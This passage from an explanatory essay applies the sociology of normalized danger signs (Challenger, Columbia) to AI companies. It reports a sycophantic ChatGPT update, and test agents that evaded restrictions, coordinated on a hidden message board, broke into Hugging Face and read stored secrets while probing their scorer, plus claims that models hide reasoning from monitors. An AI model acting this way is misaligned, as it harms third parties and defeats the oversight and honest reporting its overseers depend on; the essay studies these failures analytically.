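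The studies also provide very little information about the companies that build the most capable models. Two large multinationals refused to let Bieringer and colleagues interview their staff, and none of the other studies reports interviewing anyone at a leading AI laboratory. Ignorance is a poor explanation for delays at these companies, since Google researchers helped discover adversarial examples and OpenAI had Preamble's emails before it released ChatGPT.

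## How do organizations come to treat danger signs as normal?

An organization can know about a weakness and still gradually stop treating it as dangerous. Sociologists have studied how this happens since the 1970s, mostly by reading the inquiries that follow disasters. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the British sociologist Barry Turner (1976) compared the inquiries into three disasters, including the one at Aberfan, Wales, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children.

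Turner called the time before a disaster the incubation period. People start with shared beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. Events that contradict those beliefs then accumulate, but nobody notices them or understands what they mean. Eventually another event, often a minor one, exposes the problem and the disaster follows. People revise their beliefs only afterward, often with the help of an inquiry. At Aberfan, the heap stood on springs shown on the official map, and waste at the site had already slid in 1944 and 1963, according to the British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*.

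*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, quotes the reasons he gave in his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters* why people miss danger signs. Their beliefs may be too rigid, or a more obvious problem may distract them from a larger one. Information may get lost in a complicated situation. Safety rules may be so out of date that nobody notices when people break them. People are also reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger even as it grows.

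Turner also found that organizations disregarded complaints from outsiders. The local council at Aberfan had complained about the danger of tipping coal slurry behind the school. An engineer at the National Coal Board, which owned the heap, claimed to have inspected it in response, but he had not. Tombs (1990), writing about the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, repeats another researcher's observation that organizations may mistake informed outsiders for "uninformed alarmists". Turner thought power mattered, because a powerful organization can decide which hazards it recognizes. AI vendors do this openly when they declare jailbreaks out of scope.

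### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a disaster in which engineers had noticed, measured and recorded the danger sign. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

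In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan showed that NASA repeated the same five steps. Engineers found a sign of danger, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When the next sign appeared, engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

Space shuttle flight 41-B, launched on February 3, 1984, came back with two of its primary O-rings eroded, and Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had still held the pressure. On March 30, NASA's top-level review approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur. That flight launched a week later and returned with another eroded ring. The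 original standard had allowed no erosion, but NASA now accepted up to 0.090 inches, with a safety margin of about 5%.

The flight of January 24, 1985 was the coldest yet, with the O-rings at 53°F. Hot gas got past primary rings and, for the first time, heated a backup ring. Thiokol told NASA that cold had made this more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

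On a flight that April, a primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for one flight after another. Engineers had concluded that the leak test used too little pressure to reveal a faulty ring, so they raised it. They knew that higher pressure also blew holes in the putty protecting the rings, which let hot gas reach them.

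The five steps fit these flights better than they fit the first case of erosion, in November 1981. One ring lost 0.053 inches on that flight, the worst damage ever found on a primary ring in a joint between booster segments. None of the reviews before the next flight considered the damage, so NASA first flew with known erosion without having formally accepted it.

Some engineers never accepted the risk. In 1977, after a test showed the joint opening under pressure instead of closing, Leon Ray of NASA called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his company in writing that a failure could cost lives. Thiokol set up a team to solve the problem, but in October one of its managers began a progress report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

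### Signals, secrecy and schedules

Vaughan wanted to know why most of the engineers and managers found each decision reasonable. *System Effects*, her later chapter on both shuttle accidents, distinguishes three kinds of signal that made the danger hard to see.

Mixed signals are danger signs followed by signs that all is well. Shuttle O-ring seals came back damaged in August 1984, but the October and November flights had no such damage, which made it easy to believe engineers understood the problem. Weak signals seem unlikely to recur. The January 1985 damage followed three nights of unprecedented cold in Florida, and engineers thought such weather probably would not return. Routine signals appear so often that people take them as evidence that the machine is working as predicted. Eight of the nine flights between that January and Challenger's last had some problem with the seals.

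The people who might have intervened depended on the same engineers for their information. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organization's divisions and hierarchy hid how serious the problem was without anybody trying to hide it. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that discussed the cold reached a middle level of NASA's review, but it was cut to a single page that did not mention temperature before it reached the top level. NASA's safety staff relied on the agency for money and authority, and its outside safety panel visited only occasionally.

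Secrecy of this kind is only part of the explanation. In August 1985, NASA headquarters received a history of the erosion that the Presidential Commission later considered detailed enough to require action before the next flight. But the briefing included the engineers' conclusion that it was safe to keep flying, which made the erosion seem harmless. This supports Vaughan's emphasis on how people defined the risk.

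Congress also decided NASA's budget each year, and the agency had promised frequent flights at low cost. Vaughan argues that managers came to weigh cost and deadlines alongside engineering as a normal part of their work. They stopped flights for dangers they considered clear, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but not for long investigations of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

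### Did NASA's managers break the rules?

In the popular version of the story, managers knew that the shuttle was dangerous and broke the rules to launch it. The Presidential Commission reached a similar but more careful conclusion. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA center responsible for the boosters, the commission found that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly.

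Vaughan chose the case because she expected to find misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls finding in the National Archives that NASA consistently followed a clear procedure for making decisions. She thought the commissioners had misunderstood the managers' language. When Mulloy testified about the launch constraint, for example, the chairman struggled to see how one man could impose a constraint and then waive it. Mulloy explained that the constraint required him to present data on the problem at each flight review. Vaughan adds that following the rules made people more confident, because they believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

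The final decision shows how an ordinary rule could work against safety. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. NASA's managers challenged them, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F. NASA usually required numerical evidence that a flight was safe. This time, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) later pointed out, the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, and they had little data on how the rings behaved in the cold.

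The engineers could have made a stronger case from the records they had. The managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. If they had included the flights without ring damage, they would have seen damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

Vaughan's account is more convincing than the story of reckless managers, but she overstates how well people followed the rules. NASA required staff to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and they did not report the one for the O-rings. Five days before the launch, someone recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake. Lapses like these kept information from officials who might have stopped the flight.

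The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that a person playing Russian roulette knows he may be about to die, whereas most of NASA's managers believed the shuttle was safe. But Feynman was right that one safe flight was poor evidence that the next would be safe. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the program would still have had a $(24/25)^{24}$, or about 38%, chance of safely completing the 24 flights that came before Challenger's last launch.

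### What the Columbia accident added

Seventeen years later, NASA lost another shuttle after years of flying with a known flaw. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

Foam had damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since its first flight in 1981. NASA had expected to replace some tiles after every mission, so from the start it treated the damage as a maintenance problem. Vaughan notes that nobody wrote a series of worried memos about the foam before Columbia's last flight, like those about Challenger's O-rings. An organization can therefore accept a danger so early that its staff never raise warnings about it.

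After Challenger, NASA introduced new labels to direct attention to unfamiliar problems. Engineers called a problem "in-family" if it fell within their experience, and these problems got less attention. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the category had come to include foam strikes, although the shuttle's specifications did not allow them. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the event a lower classification than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

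While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers turned them down. The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model, although the foam that had struck the wing was about 400 times larger than the standard piece in the model's database. On January 24, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, an engineering manager told the mission's managers that there was a lot of uncertainty but no apparent danger to the flight. The chair, Linda Ham, asked whether the damage was "a turnaround issue only", meaning repairs between flights. The engineering manager agreed, and the official minutes left out the discussion.

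After Challenger, NASA replaced managers, changed its reviews and created a new safety office. But the office did not get the authority the Commission had recommended, and later budget cuts undid other improvements. Many staff believed the changes had made NASA a completely different agency. Vaughan argues that this belief made it harder for them to see that they were repeating the pattern.

Vaughan largely wrote the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents (*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, 2006), so although it reaches nearly the same conclusions as she does, it does not independently confirm them.

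### Interpreting warnings in hospitals

Hospitals have the same difficulty with ambiguous signs. If a ward reports more patient falls than usual, the nurses may be overworked, the patients may be frailer, or the staff may have become more careful about reporting. In *Early warnings, weak signals and learning from healthcare disasters*, Macrae treats identifying signs as a separate challenge from interpreting them, combining them and acting on them. He stresses what people in an organization assume and ignore.

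Macrae recommends that hospitals and regulators look for brief signs that they do not understand something, and make those signs more prominent. Macrae also recommends that they keep an updated list of the specific failures they fear, and publish what they learn about risks across the health system. The list could slow the drift that Vaughan described, because staff could check the latest "acceptable" result against it. These proposals come from an analysis of organizations, not from a trial, so they are not evidence that the approach prevents harm.

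### Are AI companies doing the same thing?

In December 2025, Johann Rehberger, the researcher who had reported the same data leak in eleven AI products, applied Vaughan's idea to AI companies. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red, he argues that the industry is gradually coming to rely too much on the output of language models, which are unreliable and which attackers can manipulate. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he explains that most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax their guard or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Like Vaughan, Rehberger also blames outside pressure, in this case from competitors, according to a summary of the essay.

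Public evidence supports the early parts of the comparison better than the most important one, the shift in what a company considers acceptable.

| Part of Vaughan's process | Public evidence about AI companies | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A sign of danger | Researchers repeatedly showed prompt injection working in products | Well |
| Official acknowledgment | OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved | Well, for OpenAI |
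| Review of the evidence | OpenAI describes some of its tests of the Atlas browser; most internal reviews are private | Partly |
| Acceptance and launch | OpenAI released Atlas with limits and accepted the remaining risk | Well, for Atlas |
| The accepted risk becomes the next baseline | No public series of standards to compare | Unknown |

The Commission could trace how much erosion NASA accepted, from none to 0.090 inches. Nobody outside an AI company can trace, for example, the proportion of prompt injections the company will tolerate before a release. Without such a record, a critic cannot tell whether the company's standard slipped or was always that low. Rehberger sensibly measures companies against the ordinary security practice of not trusting unreliable components, but Vaughan's term describes an organization departing from its own standards.

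OpenAI's public admission that prompt injection remains a risk also complicates the comparison. Most people at NASA, by contrast, thought that O-ring erosion did not threaten the shuttle. A company that knowingly accepts a danger may be making a bad decision, but it has not necessarily stopped seeing the danger. OpenAI's product teams may be less aware of the risk than those who write its security posts, but public evidence does not show whether they are.

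Structural secrecy is also possible but hard to show. The repeated leaks in Google's products could mean that its teams did not share what they learned, but the teams may equally have known about the problem and had other priorities. Competition is easy to see in the pace of releases, but not in the record of any particular safety decision.

Rehberger's argument about AI is stronger in one respect than Vaughan's was about the shuttle, because attackers, unlike cold weather, can choose when to strike. A thief may wait until an assistant can reach a bank account. A long period without attacks may therefore reflect what attackers could gain more than how secure the product is.

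### Could the theory be wrong?

Almost any accident can look like normalization of deviance afterward. Investigators know which part failed, so they search the records for earlier trouble with it, and in a complicated system they will usually find some. They can also choose where to begin their account. For Challenger, it could start with the first eroded O-ring in 1981, the 1977 test, or NASA's 1973 decision to hire Thiokol largely because it was cheap.

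*Barry Turner* quotes a related objection from Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, that accident investigations study only the systems that failed and leave out similar ones that did not. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings. If many safe organizations also tolerate growing departures from their standards, finding that these departures preceded a disaster does little to explain it.

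The same behavior can be sensible learning. An engineer who finds that a part survives more wear than expected should sometimes raise the limit. The shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and NASA would have had to largely stop flying to investigate each one as thoroughly as the O-rings needed. Vaughan accepts that focusing on accidents makes it harder to see the mistakes an organization avoided, and she notes that researchers know little about organizations that began to treat danger signs as normal and then reversed course.

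Researchers could test the theory by choosing cases before they know how they end. They could take every problem an organization has decided to tolerate, record the original limit for each, and measure how far it has moved. If Vaughan is right, problems whose limits moved without new engineering evidence should cause serious failures more often than equally dangerous problems whose limits did not move. After the Columbia accident, NASA assigned a new engineering center to review recurring problems that staff had declared harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle program. Records like those would test the theory better than a study of another famous accident.

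An AI company could run a similar test on its own products. Before each release, it would record how often prompt injection succeeds, what the assistant can reach, and which actions need a person's approval. If the company required fewer approvals because attacks had become less successful, it would be learning from evidence. If it required fewer while attacks worked as often as before and the assistant could do more damage, the records would show the shifting baseline that Rehberger's argument still lacks. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but a company can tighten one safeguard after an incident and still let others weaken.

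## What happened to warnings from AI companies' own staff and testers?

An AI company's staff and testers can raise a concern before a product is released, without having to find a reporting address or persuade a bounty program that the problem is in scope. Two cases at OpenAI show that their warnings can still fail. In April 2025 the company released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people, even though some of its testers had felt that something was wrong. In the summer of 2026 staff noticed that models under test were evading their restrictions, but the tests continued and the models broke into Hugging Face. Both cases come from OpenAI partly because it published accounts of them, so they don't show whether its competitors respond better to such warnings.

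### Research on flattery

Researchers call a language model sycophantic when its answers match what people want to hear instead of what is true or useful. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a test for this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used a language model to write short biographies of invented people with definite opinions, then gave the model under test a biography and a question on which that person had a view. On questions about philosophy and about language-processing research, the largest model gave the answer the person would have liked more than 90% of the time. Training on human feedback, the standard way to turn a language model into a helpful assistant, did not remove the sycophancy.

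*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (October 2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. One, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer. To find the cause, the researchers examined thousands of human judgments of the kind that companies use in training. People were more likely to prefer an answer that agreed with the user's beliefs, and they sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. Any developer could repeat these tests, so both papers were early warnings in the strict sense.

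The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard gave a less specific warning in August 2023. In an editorial for *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, he suggested that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, and that the conflict between that feeling and knowing it is a machine could encourage false beliefs. He had no cases to report and used invented examples, such as a patient who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. Østergaard was writing for psychiatrists and advised them to become familiar with the technology. They could have checked his idea by asking patients about chatbots, but the editorial did not describe a test that engineers could run.

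### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users soon posted screenshots of it praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

On May 2, OpenAI explained the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

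An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training scores each answer by adding a main signal $r_1$ and a user-rating signal $r_2$, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$$

An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and the user score a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so training pushes the model toward flattery.

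Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests on the new version, compared it with the old one in an A/B test on a small number of users, and had experienced staff talk to it. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the new version, but some of the staff said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But employees told The New York Times, for an investigation published in November 2025, that some of the team responsible for the model's behavior had found it too eager to validate users, and that the team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy.

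OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' subjective impressions, even though the measurements were positive. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The measurements were weaker evidence than they seemed. People in an A/B test may like a model because it is more useful or because it flatters them, so their approval did little to rule out flattery. The training had also rewarded answers that users rated highly, so users' approval partly confirmed that the training had worked, but it was not an independent check on whether the training had rewarded the right thing. Sharma and colleagues had shown a year and a half earlier that human approval is biased toward flattery. None of the automated tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

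The testers' doubt had the opposite problem. They were people who would notice flattery, but they didn't identify a harm or the conditions that produced it, so nobody could confirm or refute their doubt as stated. The published research could have supplied those details, and a few days of running published sycophancy tests could have turned the testers' impression into a number. OpenAI also already had a rule against sycophancy. Since February 2025, it had been part of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI presented the decision as a choice between launching and withholding the update, but a company with a vague warning can also take a little time to make it more precise, as Ansoff's graded responses suggest.

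Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let some users try new versions early and give more weight to hands-on testing. The company heeded the warning by changing its release rules, but only after the flattering model had reached the public, and two years and four months after Perez and colleagues published theirs.

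Østergaard wrote in 2025 that users, worried relatives and journalists had been contacting him about cases like those he had guessed might occur, and he called for systematic research. That October OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or more than half a million people if it had 800 million weekly users. The estimate shows how many vulnerable people a flattering update can reach in a few days, but not whether ChatGPT caused any of their symptoms, since many people have such symptoms without using it.

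### The Hugging Face break-in

The second warning was about AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without access to the open internet, but they left one another messages on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. They also reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

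According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol, which it now sells. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

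The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers to the test, as journalists had reported. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. The version of the scorer OpenAI was using did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

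OpenAI's report dates several signals that its staff saw before or during these events.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who knew | What they decided | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent used a message board, and agents reached the internet against the rules | An unnamed internal team | Not stated | The leaders responsible for incident response, who were still unaware of the message board in early July |
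| June 27 | A security tool detected suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff, who traced it to ExploitGym and a message board | They advised that the test did not need to stop | The same leaders |
| July 4–5 | An internal service failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | They took the service offline and repaired it; tests resumed on July 7 | The leaders did not know about the message board or why it mattered |
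| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Incident responders | They began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Hugging Face, which OpenAI told on July 20 |

The observation in late May was probably the most valuable, because the model that later led the attack was in training while agents had the message board and internet access. OpenAI found afterwards that the training had rewarded some of the agents' cheating, and that agents in one training run had probed their surroundings more as the run went on. An investigation in May might therefore have changed the model as well as the tests. The report doesn't say whether the agent the team saw was running on the same model, or what the team did with its observation.

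On June 27 the on-call staff found the message board and still advised that the test could continue. Their reasons are not public. They may have thought the alert was normal because it led back to a hacking test, where the agents were supposed to be attacking something. NASA's managers similarly classed foam strikes as "in-family" and gave them less attention. The staff also seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator-level access the day before, since the report first mentions responders finding evidence of this on July 5.

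The response on July 5 was much stronger. Staff took the damaged service offline, canceled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter controls. The next day they privately reported the flaw they had found to JFrog, the company that makes the software. This is how coordinated disclosure should work for an ordinary vulnerability. But the agents' behavior was also a failure mode, and nobody seems to have taken charge of it. OpenAI's summary of the report says the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood". The rebuild happened to erase the messages, but the models were still inclined to write them. Agents were on the internet again on July 8, the day after testing resumed.

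Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's systems, and staff did not connect it with Hugging Face until July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The tests ran for another five and a half hours after the July 19 alert, and in that time agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, stored in OpenAI's own cloud systems.

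The test itself, ExploitGym, came with a warning that some of its tasks might be impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they kept looking for another way to pass. In hindsight OpenAI could have removed the suspect tasks, but evaluators have a good reason to keep hard ones, since a task that no current model can solve may be the best measure of the next model.

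### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's two documents from August 26 describe the missed signals slightly differently. The technical report says some early signals, with hindsight, "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary says they "should have", and its list of the incident's causes includes weaknesses in how the company escalated warning signs.

Much of OpenAI's response is better monitoring. Before July it had used automated monitors to read many models' written reasoning during training, but not during these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been useful, but people at OpenAI had seen the message board more than six weeks before the break-in, and on-call staff had found it again two weeks before. An alert does little good if the person who receives it decides the test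 need not stop.

The new rules for staff may therefore matter as much as the software. OpenAI is setting out which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. Responders to the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. On June 27 the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. Under the new rule, if the system classed the alert as severe, they would have to show that it was safe to continue. The night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe.

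OpenAI also accepted delays that it had avoided before the incident. It paused one kind of training on the models it planned to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had put off releasing its next model, Astra.

### Two employees' emails

OpenAI's report covers alerts and what staff observed during the tests, but not the complaints employees had made about the monitoring months earlier. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), published in The New York Times on September 29, describes emails in which two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released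 on time. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary, adds that, according to the two employees, OpenAI introduced no further security procedures in response.

The newspaper saw the messages, so the account doesn't rest on memory alone. The warning was fairly specific. An executive could have asked which tests had monitors running and received an answer the same day. For ExploitGym in July, the answer would have been that the monitors of the models' reasoning were not running. OpenAI has since closed that gap. Still, the messages are not public in full, and the employees may have asked for something broader, more expensive or less practical than what the company eventually did.

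Outside researchers told the newspaper that they, too, had trouble getting OpenAI's attention, and that the company initially disregarded their reports. In recent months they had found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages, and others that could have given them the company's source code and users' conversations with ChatGPT. These were conventional security flaws, which vendors' policies nearly always cover, so a narrow definition of scope can't explain the delay.

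According to 杨, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every report and concern seriously, gives staff a dedicated channel for raising them, and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers submit. He acknowledged that OpenAI's safety work needed to improve faster and said the company had slowed some AI development. His claim that OpenAI acts immediately is hard to reconcile with what the researchers said. Neither side has said publicly when the researchers wrote or when OpenAI responded, which would help settle the matter.

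The complaints may go back much further. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. When OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, some former employees were not surprised. The staff's concerns were about protecting the company from intruders, so they don't show that anyone foresaw agents breaking out of a test. But they make it less likely that the two emails were an isolated complaint.

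### Secrecy, routine or haste?

Vaughan's three explanations for NASA's decisions, structural secrecy, routine signals and pressure to keep to a schedule, fit different parts of this record.

Structural secrecy fits the message board case best. One team knew about the board in May and the on-call staff knew in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not. Nothing suggests that anybody hid it from them. On-call responders had investigated the board only eight days before their own leaders had to deal with its effects, so the information failed to move up the organization as well as across it. If those leaders had known that agents were cooperating, they might have suspected that repairing one service would not be enough. Someone may have mentioned the board without the leaders taking it in, although OpenAI writes that even its existence was not apparent to them.

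Secrecy cannot explain what happened to the emails, because they went straight to top executives. The best explanation is the schedule, since the executives gave it as their reason. It is much less clear that the schedule explains the advice of June 27. OpenAI did not plan to release the model responsible for most of the attack, though the other model in the tests was a commercial one, and the people on call that day may not have been thinking about release dates at all. The emails show that OpenAI monitored its tests less closely because of haste, which left the on-call staff with less information, but there is no public evidence that haste affected their decision.

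There is evidence both for and against routine signals. OpenAI's report describes three security alerts in just over three weeks, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, which is not a constant stream. But models cheated routinely, and OpenAI calls its work against reward hacking a constant effort. Staff who regularly see agents looking for shortcuts may not be alarmed when agents leave each other notes. The repair in early July could also have been one of Vaughan's mixed signals, by making it easier to believe that the danger was over.

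Inexperience may be a simpler explanation for much of the case. Before 2026, nobody had seen a large group of AI agents organize an attack that no human had ordered. OpenAI calls this the first known incident of its kind and writes that such behavior may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. People who had never seen the danger could have had all the facts and still misjudged them. Inexperience excuses the June decision more than the decision not to monitor the tests, because monitoring is meant to catch behavior that nobody expects.

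### What the investigations left out

Much more is publicly known about what the agents did than about why people let them continue. METR and Redwood obtained about 1,300 transcripts that include agents' reasoning, so they could report why individual agents joined the attack. There is no similar public record of the staff's reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say who received the May observation, what the on-call staff considered on June 27, whether a manager reviewed their advice, or who approved the restart on July 7. It also doesn't say how many other alerts its staff were handling, which would help show whether the important ones were easy to miss.

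The outside investigation could not fill these gaps. METR says that OpenAI's investigation process, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents during training were out of scope. The agreed period began on June 26, but nearly every transcript the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later, after all the early signals. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general terms of the work. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

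METR also says that it wants to keep good relationships with AI companies and avoid discouraging them from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its drafting. Its findings on the agents are still the best available, because it could check them against a large amount of raw data. But nearly all the evidence about staff decisions comes from OpenAI, which has reasons to say little. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company over the incident when it published, and any explanation of why an employee let a test continue could become evidence in court. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded. Until it publishes more, nobody outside the company can tell whether the on-call staff made a careless decision or a careful one with poor information.

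Other companies besides OpenAI lost control of tests. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta each said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Less is publicly known about what employees at those two companies noticed beforehand.

### Doubts about the strongest models

By the autumn of 2026, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic had moved from worrying about particular tests to doubting whether their companies should release their best models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 24, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some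 insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees complained that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that their employers would put profits first.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff. As reported, their fears are also too general to count as early warnings in the strict sense, because the article gives no test that an outsider could repeat. Staff may well have more exact evidence. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. The companies could check this claim, and it would matter a great deal if true, because OpenAI's main technical remedy after the Hugging Face break-in was to monitor models' reasoning.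 The monitoring worked well when OpenAI tried it on the records from July, but those agents had written openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer.

In their responses, neither company disputed that the danger is serious. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. That delay would count as heeding a warning if employees' concerns prompted it, but Anthropic did not say that they had.

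The companies' staff have also debated keeping the strongest models for internal use, which would prevent customers from misusing them against the public while letting the companies still use them in their own research. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face case supports this objection, because the model that did most of the damage was used only inside OpenAI's research systems until it broke out.

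## When do too many warnings stop people from responding?

A company can overlook most of the serious reports it receives even if nobody there is tired or careless. Suppose that 10,000 reports reach its triage team in a year and 1% of them, or 100, describe a serious flaw. The team reads everything and flags the reports that deserve a full investigation. It flags 90% of the serious reports and only 5% of the rest, which would be a good record. That comes to 90 serious reports and 495 others, so about 15% of the 585 flagged reports are serious:

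$$P(\text{serious}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.90\times 0.01}{0.90\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.99}\approx 0.154$$

Only 90 of the 585 alarms point to serious flaws because unimportant reports outnumber serious ones by 99 to 1, and a small error rate on so many reports produces a lot of false alarms. Still, engineers who investigate all 585 will catch 90 of the 100 serious flaws.

Now suppose the number of reports grows tenfold and the company hires nobody. The engineers can still investigate only 585 reports a year, and we assume for simplicity that they pick these at random from the flagged ones.

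| Situation | Reports | Serious | Flagged | Serious share of flagged | Serious flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
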